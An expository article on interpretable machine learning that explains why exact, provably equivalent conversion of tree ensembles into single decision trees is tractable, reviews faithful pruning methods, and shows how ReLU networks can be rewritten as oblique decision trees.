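# Why neural networks are hard to convert exactly into transparent models

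## What does it mean to replace a neural network with a faithful transparent model?

Replacing a neural network with a transparent model means building a second model, such as a small decision tree, that gives the same answers as the network and that a person can follow from start to finish. Researchers can do this for forests of decision trees, which are also opaque, and prove that the two models agree on every possible input. For neural networks, they mostly use methods that come with no such proof. They commonly explain this by saying that networks are too non-linear for an optimisation method to capture. How good that reason is depends on what the replacement is required to do, and people use the same terms for several different requirements.

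### Trees, forests and networks

Each of these models is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case (the features, such as an applicant's income or a tumour's diameter) and returns an output, often a class such as "approve" or "refuse".

A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of tests. Each test compares a feature with a threshold, and the result determines which branch the case follows, until it reaches a leaf that holds the class. People usually consider trees interpretable because anyone can see the path a case takes and the features that led to the prediction, as the operations researcher Thibaut Vidal explains in the seminar slides *Combinatorial Optimization and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021).

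A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, is a set of decision trees whose votes or scores are added up. In the simplest version, each tree's vote has a weight, and the output is the class with the largest total. Even if each tree is small, a reader who wants to know why ten trees returned "refuse" has to follow ten paths and add up the results. To see what would have changed the outcome, the reader has to work out how those paths interact.

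A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. In a ReLU network each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is one small enough to write on a line, for an imaginary lender, with income $a$ and debt $b$ in thousands of dollars and two hidden units:

$$s(a,b) = \max(0,\ a-40) \;-\; 10\,\max(0,\ b-90)$$

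The output is "approve" if $s$ is above zero and "refuse" otherwise. An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 50 gets a score of 30, so the network approves the application. If the debt rises to 95, the score becomes 30 − 50 = −20, and the network refuses it. Anyone with a little patience can read this network, but nobody can read one with thousands of units, even though it is the same sort of formula.

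People want a readable substitute mostly where a wrong output hurts someone. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, mention opaque tools for predicting reoffending that were no more accurate or fair than the judgement of non-experts, and recruitment tools that discriminated by age. A readable model makes such faults easier to find. Vidal and Ferry, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, prefer to train a readable model directly on the data wherever that works. It often doesn't work on complex tasks, where a single decision tree rarely predicts as well as an ensemble. Another common option is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation method, but Vidal points out that when something odd happens, there may then be two models to debug. A substitute that provably computes the same function avoids this problem because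 one can discard the original.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate another model, with or without a guarantee that the two agree. The usual way to get one is distillation: run the complex model (the teacher) on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the simpler model (the student) on those outputs instead of on the true answers. If $h$ is the original and $g$ the surrogate, Vidal and Ferry write the general task as

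$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is some family of readable models, $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from $h$, $R$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much departure one will accept for a simpler model.

Most of what matters is hidden in $L$. One can measure agreement on a sample, and that gives fidelity, the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution $D$ on which the two models agree:

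$$\text{fidelity}_D(g,h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = h(x)\,]$$

Alternatively, one can require that $g(x) = h(x)$ for every possible input $x$. A surrogate that meets this condition is faithful. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) imposes the condition on a single tree that replaces a forest, over the whole space of $p$ real-valued features. The condition does not depend on the input distribution, so it also covers inputs that will never occur in practice.

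A transparent model is one whose whole decision procedure a person can read and follow, so its size matters. Researchers do not agree on what makes a model interpretable, but Vidal and Ferry report general agreement that trees, rules and scoring systems are comprehensible when they have few parameters. A tree with two thousand leaves is not transparent, even though each of its tests is simple. A faithful transparent model must meet both requirements at once. Either is trivial to meet alone, since a network is perfectly faithful to itself and a single-leaf tree that always outputs "approve" is as readable as a model can be.

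(In computer security, "model extraction" means copying somebody's model by querying it, for theft or as preparation for another attack, and whether a person can read the copy is beside the point.)

A surrogate for the lender's network could be a tree with one test, which outputs "approve" if income is above 40 and "refuse" otherwise. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants. For the 970 with incomes above 40 and debts under 90, both models output "approve". For the 20 with incomes of 40 or less, both output "refuse". The other 10 each had an income of 70 and a debt of 95, and for them the network outputs "refuse" but the tree outputs "approve". The two models agree on 990 of the 1,000 applicants, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 99%.

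The tree is not faithful, and a single applicant on whom the models differ would be enough to show this. The ten disagreements are also not random. The tree leaves out debt entirely, so someone who reads it will wrongly conclude that debt plays no part in the lender's decisions. The 99% fidelity is less impressive than it sounds because the network approves nearly everyone, and a tree that always outputs "approve" would reach 97%. Calculating fidelity separately for each class helps. The tree agrees with all of the network's approvals but with only 20 of its 30 refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes this per-class calculation as one used for imbalanced data.

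The 99% also depends partly on the applicants. If the lender opens a branch where 300 of every 1,000 people have an income of 70 and a debt of 95, and the models agree on the rest, fidelity falls to 70% without any change to either model. If the original records had contained none of the ten cases where the models disagree, measured fidelity would have been 100%, but the tree would still differ from the network on those cases. Vidal makes the more general point that training on sampled outputs does not guarantee faithfulness unless the original's complete behaviour can be inferred from the sample.

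A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model, or be faithful to it, whether or not the model is right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained surrogates for networks that predict a number and found that a surrogate could follow the network closely while missing the gains in accuracy that made the network better than a simple model. In several cases the high-fidelity surrogate did worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. A faithful surrogate would keep those gains along with every mistake the network makes, which is what an auditor wants.

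### Same outputs, same procedure

A transparent model can agree with the original on typical inputs without agreeing on all inputs, and work on forests illustrates the difference. An exact tree has to reproduce the forest everywhere, including on impossible combinations such as a pregnant man, and many of its branches exist only to cover such combinations. Vidal and colleagues therefore tried cutting away every split that had no training example on one of its sides. The cut trees still match the forest on the training data, but they are no longer guaranteed to match it elsewhere. On four of the six datasets, accuracy on new cases did not change to three decimals. On breast-cancer data it fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the cuts had changed outputs for realistic patients too.

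An intermediate option is to prove agreement only on a restricted set of inputs, such as those that meet some criterion of plausibility. Vidal and Ferry describe several methods of this kind for tree ensembles. The proof guarantees agreement only within that set, so its value depends on how well the set is chosen.

Two models can give the same output on every input without following the same internal procedure. A forest of ten trees follows ten paths and counts votes, while the single tree that exactly matches it follows one path. In the example that Vidal and colleagues illustrate, the single tree starts with a test that no tree in the forest has at its root. Similarly, a faithful surrogate for a network would let a reader work out every output the network gives, but not what its hidden units are doing.

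"Faithful" has a second meaning. In research on language models, it usually describes an explanation that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it this way in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They found that many tests of faithfulness rely on a seldom-stated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. For deterministic models, it is safe enough to assume that the same reasoning process gives the same predictions, so a surrogate that gives different outputs cannot be running the same procedure. But two models can also make the same predictions through different reasoning processes, as the forest and its tree do.

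Large networks provide some evidence too, though it is less clean. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones changed each model's answer. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. This suggests that models agree more on the answer than on what drives it, but part of the agreement on answers comes from the questions having right answers, and the gap could even reverse when both models in a pair were correct. These models also only resemble one another, so the experiment does not test what happens when outputs match exactly, a question that the example of the forest and its tree settles much more simply.

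Faithfulness to the network's reasoning is also much harder to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. Equality of outputs, which is what the argument about networks and trees concerns, may be very hard to prove, but it is clear what would count as a proof.

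### Two things a heuristic can fail to guarantee

A heuristic is a procedure without a guarantee, and it makes a large difference which guarantee is missing.

Distillation does not guarantee that the student agrees with the teacher. The student may match the teacher on every sampled input and differ from it on any other, as the one-test tree did.

Other methods guarantee agreement with the original model but not the smallest possible result. Vidal and colleagues built such a method for forests. Their exact algorithm searches for the smallest faithful tree, which gets slow as the number of features grows. The fast version samples 1,000 small random boxes of the input space and uses them to pick a promising split, without proving it is the best one. But before it closes a branch with a leaf, an integer-programming solver (software that can prove statements about problems with whole-number choices)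 must prove that the forest gives a single class throughout that region. If the solver finds an exception, the algorithm keeps splitting. The finished tree therefore agrees with the forest everywhere. On six datasets, it was on average 23% deeper than the optimum and had 20% more leaves.

An auditor of the lender can accept a tree that is a fifth larger than necessary, but a tree that silently leaves out debt is useless for the audit, or worse. So we learn little from hearing that only heuristics are available for neural networks, unless we also know whether they produce oversized trees or unfaithful ones.

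### The argument from non-linearity

The claim that networks resist exact conversion appears in the review of earlier work in Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer's paper, which the conference proceedings list under two names, as Vidal and Schiffer (2020). They go through several methods for compressing or simplifying networks and observe that, since networks are "highly non-linear" and even less transparent than tree ensembles, these methods remain "predominantly heuristic" and faithfulness is "typically not achievable". A little later they add that networks have structures "that cannot be easily captured in an optimization approach", whereas the construction of decision trees is "generally amenable" to one. Set out in order, the reasoning is:

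1. Neural networks are highly non-linear.
2. An optimisation method cannot easily capture a structure of that kind.
3. So extracting an exactly equivalent transparent model from a network is out of reach.
4. So heuristics are what remains.
5. Tree ensembles differ, because trees are amenable to optimisation.

This passing remark explains why the paper is about forests. The paper's theorems and experiments all concern tree ensembles, and none of them is meant to prove the claim about networks. The original wording, which includes "typically" and "easily", is also softer than the numbered version, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a failed impossibility proof. Still, the idea is widespread. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing in the same year about the other kind of faithfulness, also point to "deeply non-linear" decision boundaries and call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn".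 They reason that an interpretation is an approximation and so must lose information somewhere. That argument works for approximations, but it doesn't apply to an exact conversion, which loses no information about the outputs.

Several of the steps are less clear than they look. The paper does not define "highly non-linear", and a forest is also non-linear, because its output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold. The two families also overlap. *Neural Random Forests* (2016) shows that any regression tree (a tree that outputs a number) can be seen as a particular neural network. So some networks are equivalent to decision trees, and whatever prevents the conversion cannot be a property of every network.

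The inference to step 3, that exact extraction is out of reach, also relies on the record up to 2020, when the existing methods for networks were mostly heuristic. But many of those methods aimed for a compact model that performs about as well as the original, so their not producing exact copies is little evidence about whether anyone could. The heuristics in step 4 might also lack a guarantee that the tree agrees with the network, or lack only a guarantee that it is the smallest such tree. The remark plainly means agreement, but difficulty in finding the smallest equivalent tree would not by itself make it hard to find an equivalent tree.

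Step 5 has a different kind of gap. The work that Vidal and colleagues cite for it is about building good decision trees from data. A tree that replaces a network would also be a decision tree, so if trees are easy to optimise over, that should help with networks as much as with forests. The difference must therefore come from the model being replaced. Forests don't make the problem easy in the worst case, because the same paper proves that finding the smallest faithful tree for a forest is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast). Even checking whether a given tree is faithful is NP-hard. But a forest's thresholds divide the input space into a finite grid of boxes, and the output is constant within each box.

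## How can a forest of decision trees be turned into one exact tree?

An exact conversion is possible because the grid has a finite number of boxes, and a new tree only has to give the same class as the forest in each one. Vidal and colleagues call the smallest tree that does this a born-again tree. They took the name from Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 used a forest to generate training data for a single tree. That tree came close to the forest's accuracy but was not guaranteed to match its outputs.

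### The grid

The method starts with a list. For each feature $j$, one collects every threshold that any tree in the forest applies to that feature, and calls the set $H_j$. These thresholds cut the feature's range into $|H_j|+1$ intervals. Choosing one interval for each of the $p$ features gives a box, or cell, and the number of cells is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} (|H_j|+1)$$

Each test in a decision tree cuts a box in two, so every branch of the tree corresponds to a larger box made of neighbouring cells, which Vidal and colleagues call a region. A region covers an unbroken run of intervals on every feature. Among $m$ intervals there are $m(m+1)/2$ such runs, so the number of regions is

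$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(|H_j|+1)(|H_j|+2)}{2}$$

Take a forest of three trees with a single test each. The first votes for class 1 when $x_1 > 2$, the second when $x_1 > 5$ and the third when $x_2 > 3$. Otherwise each votes for class 0, and the majority wins. Here $H_1 = \{2, 5\}$ and $H_2 = \{3\}$, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells and 6 × 3 = 18 regions. The forest's output in each cell is:

| | $x_1 \le 2$ | $2 < x_1 \le 5$ | $x_1 > 5$ |
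|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 > 3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 \le 3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the left column the first two trees both vote 0, and in the right column they both vote 1, so the third tree's vote makes no difference. It decides the outcome only in the middle column.

Six cells are easy to list, but the counts multiply with each added feature. A forest with four thresholds on each of eight features has 390,625 cells and about 2.6 billion regions. With 17 such features it would have roughly $10^{20}$ regions, too many for any computer to visit.

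### Searching for the shallowest tree

The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. Write $\Phi(R)$ for the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest throughout region $R$. If every cell in $R$ has the same class, a single leaf is enough and the depth is zero. Otherwise the tree must begin with some test, which puts threshold $l$ of feature $j$ at the root and divides $R$ into a lower part $R^-_{jl}$ and an upper part $R^+_{jl}$. The best tree for $R$ then consists of that test and the best trees for the two parts:

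$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have one class} \\ 1 + \min_{j,\,l}\ \max\{\Phi(R^-_{jl}),\ \Phi(R^+_{jl})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm applies this rule to the whole input space, then to its parts, and so on down to single cells. Different sequences of cuts often lead to the same region. In the example, cutting at 2 and then at 5 isolates the middle column, as does cutting at 5 and then at 2. The algorithm therefore stores the answer for each region and reuses it, a technique called dynamic programming. It also doesn't need to check separately whether a region has only one class, which could require inspecting an enormous number of cells. If both parts of a region have depth zero and the same class, the whole region also has depth zero.

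Two properties let the algorithm avoid most of the computation. First, a region needs a tree at least as deep as any region inside it does, because a tree that is correct on the larger region is also correct on the smaller one. So once the algorithm knows the minimum depth for a part, it has a lower bound for the whole, and it can stop searching as soon as it finds a tree of that depth.

The algorithm can also save time by choosing the order in which it tries the thresholds of one feature. Raising the threshold enlarges the lower part and shrinks the upper part, so the lower part can't get shallower and the upper part can't get deeper. If the lower part is already at least as deep as the upper part, no higher threshold can give a shallower tree, and the reverse holds when the upper part is deeper. The algorithm can therefore start in the middle of the list and discard half of the remaining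 thresholds each time, which takes about four attempts for a list of 15.

In the example, the algorithm first tries the cut at $x_1 = 5$. The region where $x_1 > 5$ is all class 1 and needs no test. The region where $x_1 \leq 5$ has three cells of class 0 and one of class 1, and needs two tests, so this cut gives a tree of depth 3. Because that region alone needs two tests, no tree for the whole space can have a depth below 2. The cut at $x_1 = 2$ also gives depth 3. The algorithm then tries $x_2 = 3$. In the lower row the class is 1 exactly when $x_1 > 5$, and in the upper row exactly when $x_1 > 2$, so each row needs one test. This tree has depth 2, which equals the lower bound, so the search ends. The shallowest faithful tree tests $x_2$ at the root, although two of the forest's three trees test $x_1$.

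The recursion needs the forest's list of thresholds, and after the first step it uses the forest only to look up the class of a cell. It would work equally well for any model whose output is constant within each box of a known finite grid, however the model computes that output.

### Why no method is fast on every forest

The hardness theorem of Vidal and colleagues holds whether we measure a tree's size by its depth, by its number of leaves, or by one of these with the other breaking ties. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a forest. A 3-SAT puzzle has $k$ conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. Each statement has the form "$x$ is true" or "$x$ is false" for some variable $x$. The task is to find out whether any assignment of the variables meets all $k$ conditions.

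Each condition becomes a tree of depth three that tests the condition's three variables. The leaf where the condition fails votes FALSE, and the other seven vote TRUE. The forest also includes $k-1$ single-leaf trees that vote FALSE. With $2k-1$ votes in all, TRUE wins only if all $k$ condition trees vote for it, which happens only when the assignment meets every condition. If the puzzle has no solution, the forest outputs FALSE everywhere, and its smallest faithful tree is a single leaf labelled FALSE. That leaf is not faithful if the puzzle has a solution, because the forest outputs TRUE there. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

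The same construction shows that checking whether a finished tree matches the forest is NP-hard, because checking a single leaf labelled FALSE against the forest would solve the logic puzzle. Restricting the forest to shallow trees doesn't help, because no tree in the proof is deeper than three. But the theorem is about the worst case, and a forest trained on medical records doesn't usually encode a logic puzzle.

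### How large the exact trees are

For their experiments, Vidal and colleagues picked six datasets of 7 to 17 features on which a forest of ten trees clearly beat a single tree trained in the ordinary way. They sorted continuous features into ten levels, trained forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three, and repeated everything on ten different splits of the data. The sorting makes the task easier, since it allows at most nine thresholds per feature. The averages were:

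| Dataset | Features | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the shallowest tree | Fewest possible leaves | Shallowest tree after cutting | Seconds to find the shallowest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 | 39.09 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12 | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 | 0.01 |
| FICO (credit) | 17 | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 | 0.05 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 8 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 0.01 |
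| Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 | 0.91 |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 | 0.37 |
| Average | | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 | 6.74 |

The algorithm turned a forest with 51 leaves into a tree with 567 leaves when it minimised depth, and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. A tree with fewer leaves can have longer paths. On the diabetes data, minimising leaves instead of depth increased the depth from 9.6 to 15.

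The size of the exact tree varies widely between datasets. On HTRU2 it can have as few as 12 leaves, which makes it simpler than the forest, and the trees for COMPAS and FICO, with 37 and 39 leaves, are still readable with some patience. The breast-cancer trees average 890 leaves over the ten forests, which is too many to read in practice, and no smaller faithful trees exist because the algorithm finds the minimum. Size also depends on chance in training. The ten breast-cancer forests learned from largely overlapping data, yet their shallowest exact trees had anywhere from 541 to 4,091 leaves.

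Depth is less of a problem. Replacing every leaf of one tree with a copy of the next tree, and repeating this through the forest, always gives a faithful tree. The smallest possible depth is therefore never more than the sum of the trees' depths, which is at most 30 for these forests. The converted trees had an average depth of 9.3, and the deepest had a depth of 13.

Vidal and colleagues tested what affects the computing time by drawing smaller datasets at random from the FICO data. The time grew exponentially with the number of features but depended much less on the number of trees. It fell with more training examples, because the trees then resembled one another more and used fewer different thresholds.

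FICO has the most features of the six datasets, 17, but took only a twentieth of a second, while breast cancer, with nine, took 39 seconds. The likely reason is the number of thresholds. FICO's features are all yes-or-no questions, which allow one threshold each and at most $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, regions. Nine features with five thresholds each would allow nearly 800 billion.

### Giving up size or faithfulness

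When Vidal and colleagues removed the splits that had no training examples on one side, the average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, fewer than in the forest itself, and average accuracy on new cases went from 0.804 to 0.803. The smaller tree suits someone who wants a good small classifier and doesn't need a guarantee that it matches the forest. Models with nearly equal accuracy can still give different outputs, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different people.

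In *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles*, a master's thesis that Vidal co-supervised, Suknaic (2021) argues that exact reproduction forces trees so large that they are no longer interpretable. The thesis instead fixes a depth and looks for the tree of that depth that agrees best with the forest. Agreement is a weighted total over the cells, with each cell weighted either by its volume or by how much of the data falls in it. One algorithm finds a provably optimal tree, but its running time again grows exponentially with the number of features. Two heuristics are faster but don't guarantee the best agreement. With a maximum depth of 6, the average accuracy was within 1% of the forest's for the exact search and within 2% for the heuristics. Because the depth is limited, even the optimal tree may differ from the forest.

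One can also use the fast version of the algorithm, which keeps the tree faithful to the forest but can make it larger. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds to find the shallowest tree and 234 seconds to find the one with the fewest leaves. On the breast cancer dataset, it took about one second, while the search for the fewest leaves took 23 minutes. Its trees had at most 5% more leaves than the minimum on COMPAS and FICO, but 48% more on breast cancer, where even the smallest tree was far too large to read. Vidal and colleagues also ran the fast version in under a minute on larger datasets, including one with 50 features and more than 130,000 cases.

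### Compiling larger forests

*An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) builds a faithful tree by chaining the forest's trees together, without searching for the smallest one. Each path follows the first tree to a leaf, records its vote, and continues into a copy of the second tree. After the last tree's vote, the path ends in a leaf labeled with the majority class. Done naively, chaining ten trees with eight leaves each would give $8^{10}$ leaves, more than a billion.

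Several shortcuts keep the final tree smaller without changing any output. The algorithm skips a test when earlier tests on the same path already determine its result. It ends a path as soon as no other class can match the leading class's votes, and it looks ahead to trees later in the chain whose votes are already certain. It also stores identical subtrees only once.

In the three-tree example, plain chaining gives eight leaves. With the shortcuts, a case with $x_1 \le 2$ gets a 0 from the first tree and must also get a 0 from the second, so its path ends there. A case with $x_1 > 5$ gets two votes for class 1, so its path ends too. Only cases with $2 < x_1 \le 5$ go on to the test of $x_2$. The resulting tree has four leaves, which is the minimum because the output depends on all three thresholds. Its depth is 3, one more than necessary, because the algorithm took the trees in the order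 given and put $x_1$ at the root.

Murtovi and colleagues tested this on 19 datasets with forests of 15 to 100 trees, none deeper than four. They compared it with a method that Gossen and Steffen published in 2021, which produces a decision diagram. A decision diagram is like a tree, but its branches can merge and the tests come in the same order on every path. The fastest version of the new method was 13.6 times faster by geometric mean, and its results were about three times larger. For one forest of 100 trees on seven features, the time fell from 55 minutes to 20 seconds. The new method did much worse on one dataset with 20 features, taking 57 minutes instead of two and a half and producing 107 million nodes, compared with 191,000 in the diagram.

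The number of trees is a poor guide to the size of the result. One forest of 100 trees and 2,904 nodes contained only ten different tests and shrank to a diagram of 15 nodes. Another had 15 trees and 465 nodes but 225 different tests, and its diagram had 9.3 million nodes. This fits the formula for the number of cells, since repeated tests add no cells, and even a few trees can make an extremely fine grid if they contain many different tests.

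A faithful tree with a million nodes is not transparent, but software can still use it. Murtovi and colleagues mainly intend their trees for programs that compute explanations, such as a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the output.

### Keeping the forest but with fewer trees

Another line of work leaves the model as an ensemble and removes the trees it can do without. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, do this mainly for boosted ensembles, where the training method adds trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If $H(x;\alpha)$ is the class that the ensemble gives to input $x$ when its trees have weights $\alpha$, the task is to find new weights $w$ that solve

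$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x;w) = H(x;\alpha) \ \text{ for every } x$$

where $\|w\|_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. A tree with weight zero drops out. This problem is NP-hard too, by the same reduction from 3-SAT.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds a small set of weights that reproduces the original classes on a finite list of inputs. In the second, a solver searches the entire input space for counterexamples, which are inputs that the reduced ensemble classifies differently from the original. Since both ensembles are constant within each cell, the solver only has to consider which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. If it finds counterexamples, they are added to the list and the first step runs again. If it proves that none exist, the two ensembles are the same function. The loop must end because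 the number of cells is finite.

Minimising the number of non-zero weights is slow, so Emine and colleagues also tried minimising the sum of the weights, which is much easier. This doesn't guarantee the smallest ensemble, but the result is still faithful because the check for counterexamples is unchanged. For ensembles of 50 trees, it matched the minimum size on ten of 11 datasets and took about two minutes instead of 75 on the slowest one.

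With this version they pruned ensembles of up to 1,000 trees built with AdaBoost, a common boosting method. On average, 28 trees remained from ensembles of 100, and 79 from ensembles of 1,000. The hardest case with 1,000 trees took about seven and a half hours. On COMPAS and FICO, where every feature is a yes-or-no question, 13 and 18 trees respectively were enough, whether the original had 100 or 1,000. The pruning depends on reweighting the trees that remain. In one FICO ensemble of 200 trees, the algorithm raised the weight of a late tree from about 30 to about 1,300 to compensate for trees it had removed.

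They also ran three pruning methods that do not guarantee agreement with the original ensemble, and set them to keep the same number of trees as the exact method. For the ensembles of 100 trees, the best of the three agreed with the original on 88% of test cases, and its accuracy was 82% against the original's 86%. So at these sizes, the exact method gave a better classifier as well as a guarantee of agreement.

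In some ensembles, removing any tree would change the output. In the three-tree example, each tree contributes a threshold that affects the output somewhere. Even when pruning works, the result is still an ensemble. A reader of the 79 remaining trees has to add up 79 weighted votes, so pruning produces a smaller, faithful model, but usually not a transparent one.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) improves both steps. Its solver looks for any counterexample, whereas the earlier one looked for the input with the largest disagreement. The reported speed-up is up to 37 times in the least favourable setting for random forests, and much larger in general. Within 20 hours, the method found faithful weights for forests of 200 trees, with depths of five and seven, on ten of 11 datasets. It can also train new trees before it prunes, since the best small ensemble may need trees that the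 original doesn't contain. This halved the size of the faithful ensemble on COMPAS but made no difference on FICO, where 58 of 100 trees remained.

The size of forest that exact methods can now handle depends on the goal. Finding a provably smallest single tree is practical for about ten shallow trees on a modest number of features. A faithful single tree of any size can often be built from 100 trees of depth four, if there is room to store millions of nodes. Faithful pruning works for hundreds of random-forest trees or 1,000 boosted ones. These are still small models by machine-learning standards, and their inputs are tables with at most a few dozen columns.

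### Agreement on part of the input space

Akkerman and colleagues reduced the 58 trees that remained on FICO to 3 by requiring agreement only on inputs where the forest's winning class leads by more than a fixed margin. They reason that equally accurate models often disagree on close calls, so copying the forest there preserves an arbitrary choice. That is reasonable if the aim is a compact classifier, but an auditor might object that close calls are where an applicant could have received the other answer, and would want to know how the original model decides them. A second relaxation drops inputs that look implausible compared with the training data. The paper's most impressive results, in which forests of up to 100 trees typically shrink to between one and six, use both relaxations and are therefore not exact conversions.

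*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) requires exact agreement with the original ensemble only on plausible inputs, and attaches a probability to plausibility. The method fits a simple statistical model to the data to score how unusual each input is. It then scores a separate set of real cases and sets a cutoff so that a chosen share of them, say 95%, falls below it. With 99 cases, the cutoff would be the 95th-lowest score. The solver looks for counterexamples only among inputs below the cutoff, and the pruned ensemble provably agrees with the original on all of those inputs. In a two-dimensional illustration, pruning reduced 30 trees to 11 when agreement was required everywhere, and to 4 when it was required only in the plausible region. Across 12 datasets, the method improved compression by up to 30% over fully faithful pruning, with a similar share of matching predictions.

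The method links the two kinds of agreement described separately in section 1. If new cases come from the same source as the 99, each has at least a 95% chance of falling below the cutoff, where the models cannot differ. Fidelity on such cases should therefore be at least 95%. That figure no longer holds if the lender opens a branch with different kinds of applicants, but the proof still covers every applicant below the cutoff, and the lender can check whether each new applicant is below it.

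## Can a neural network be rewritten exactly as a decision tree?

A ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree if the tree may use oblique tests and its leaves may hold formulas. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, whereas the trees in section 2 tested one feature at a time. The formula in each leaf is an affine function, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

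The algorithm for forests does not work on neural networks, because it needs a known grid of boxes with a constant output in each, which a network lacks. A network's score varies continuously, and the boundaries where its behaviour changes are usually slanted. But a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces and acts as a linear model on each one.

### One affine function per activation pattern

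A hidden unit in a ReLU network is on when its weighted input is positive. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off.

Write $h_0 = x$ for the input and $h_i$ for the outputs of hidden layer $i$, with weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$:

$$h_i = \max(0,\ W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Now fix an activation pattern and consider only the inputs that have it. For each layer, let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by $D_i$ keeps the values of the units that are on and erases the rest. For these inputs the maximum does exactly the same, so

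$$h_i = D_i\,(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The maximum has disappeared, and only multiplication and addition remain. For a network with two hidden layers and the output $f(x) = W_3 h_2 + b_3$, substituting one layer into the next gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1}_{A}\, x \;+\; \underbrace{W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3}_{c}$$

$A$ and $c$ are constant for a given pattern, so the network computes the same affine function $Ax + c$ for every input with that pattern. Additional layers only add factors to the products.

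The same substitution gives the tests for the tree. A first-layer unit is on when its entry in $W_1 x + b_1$ is positive, which is an oblique test on the input. Once the tree has tested every first-layer unit, $D_1$ is known, and the weighted inputs of the second layer are $W_2 D_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Each of these is affine in $x$ for that fixed $D_1$, so it gives another oblique test, even though $h_1$, which it depends on, is not affine in $x$ overall.

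The tree therefore has one level for each hidden unit, taken layer by layer. The tests for the first layer are the same on every branch. From the second layer on, a unit's test differs between branches because it depends on which earlier units are on. Each path ends in a leaf that holds the $Ax + c$ for that path's complete on/off pattern. A two-class classifier needs one more test, which compares the score with a threshold. With more classes, the tree compares the scores in pairs. These tests are also oblique, because the difference between two affine functions is affine.

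Every input follows the path that matches its activation pattern and arrives at the function the network computes for it, so the tree and the network give the same output on every possible input. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) state as a theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree. They add that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge.

A ReLU network is exactly affine except where some unit switches on or off. So in step 1 of the argument from non-linearity, the claim that networks are "highly non-linear" has to mean something like "made of many affine pieces", which is a claim about size rather than the kind of function.

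### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs and the hidden units

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The network outputs class 1 when $h_1 + h_2 > 1$ and class 0 otherwise. The sum equals $|x_1 - x_2|$, so class 1 contains the inputs whose two features differ by more than 1. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same function as its running example, with a threshold of 0.5, because it is one of the simplest tasks that no linear rule can solve.

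Two units that can each be on or off give four conceivable patterns. If the first unit is on and the second is off, the formula above becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix} = x_1 - x_2$$

The four cases are:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | Score | Class 1 when |
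|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | none | | |
| on | off | $x_1 > x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ |
| off | on | $x_2 > x_1$ | $x_2 - x_1$ | $x_2 - x_1 > 1$ |
| off | off | the line $x_1 = x_2$ | 0 | never |

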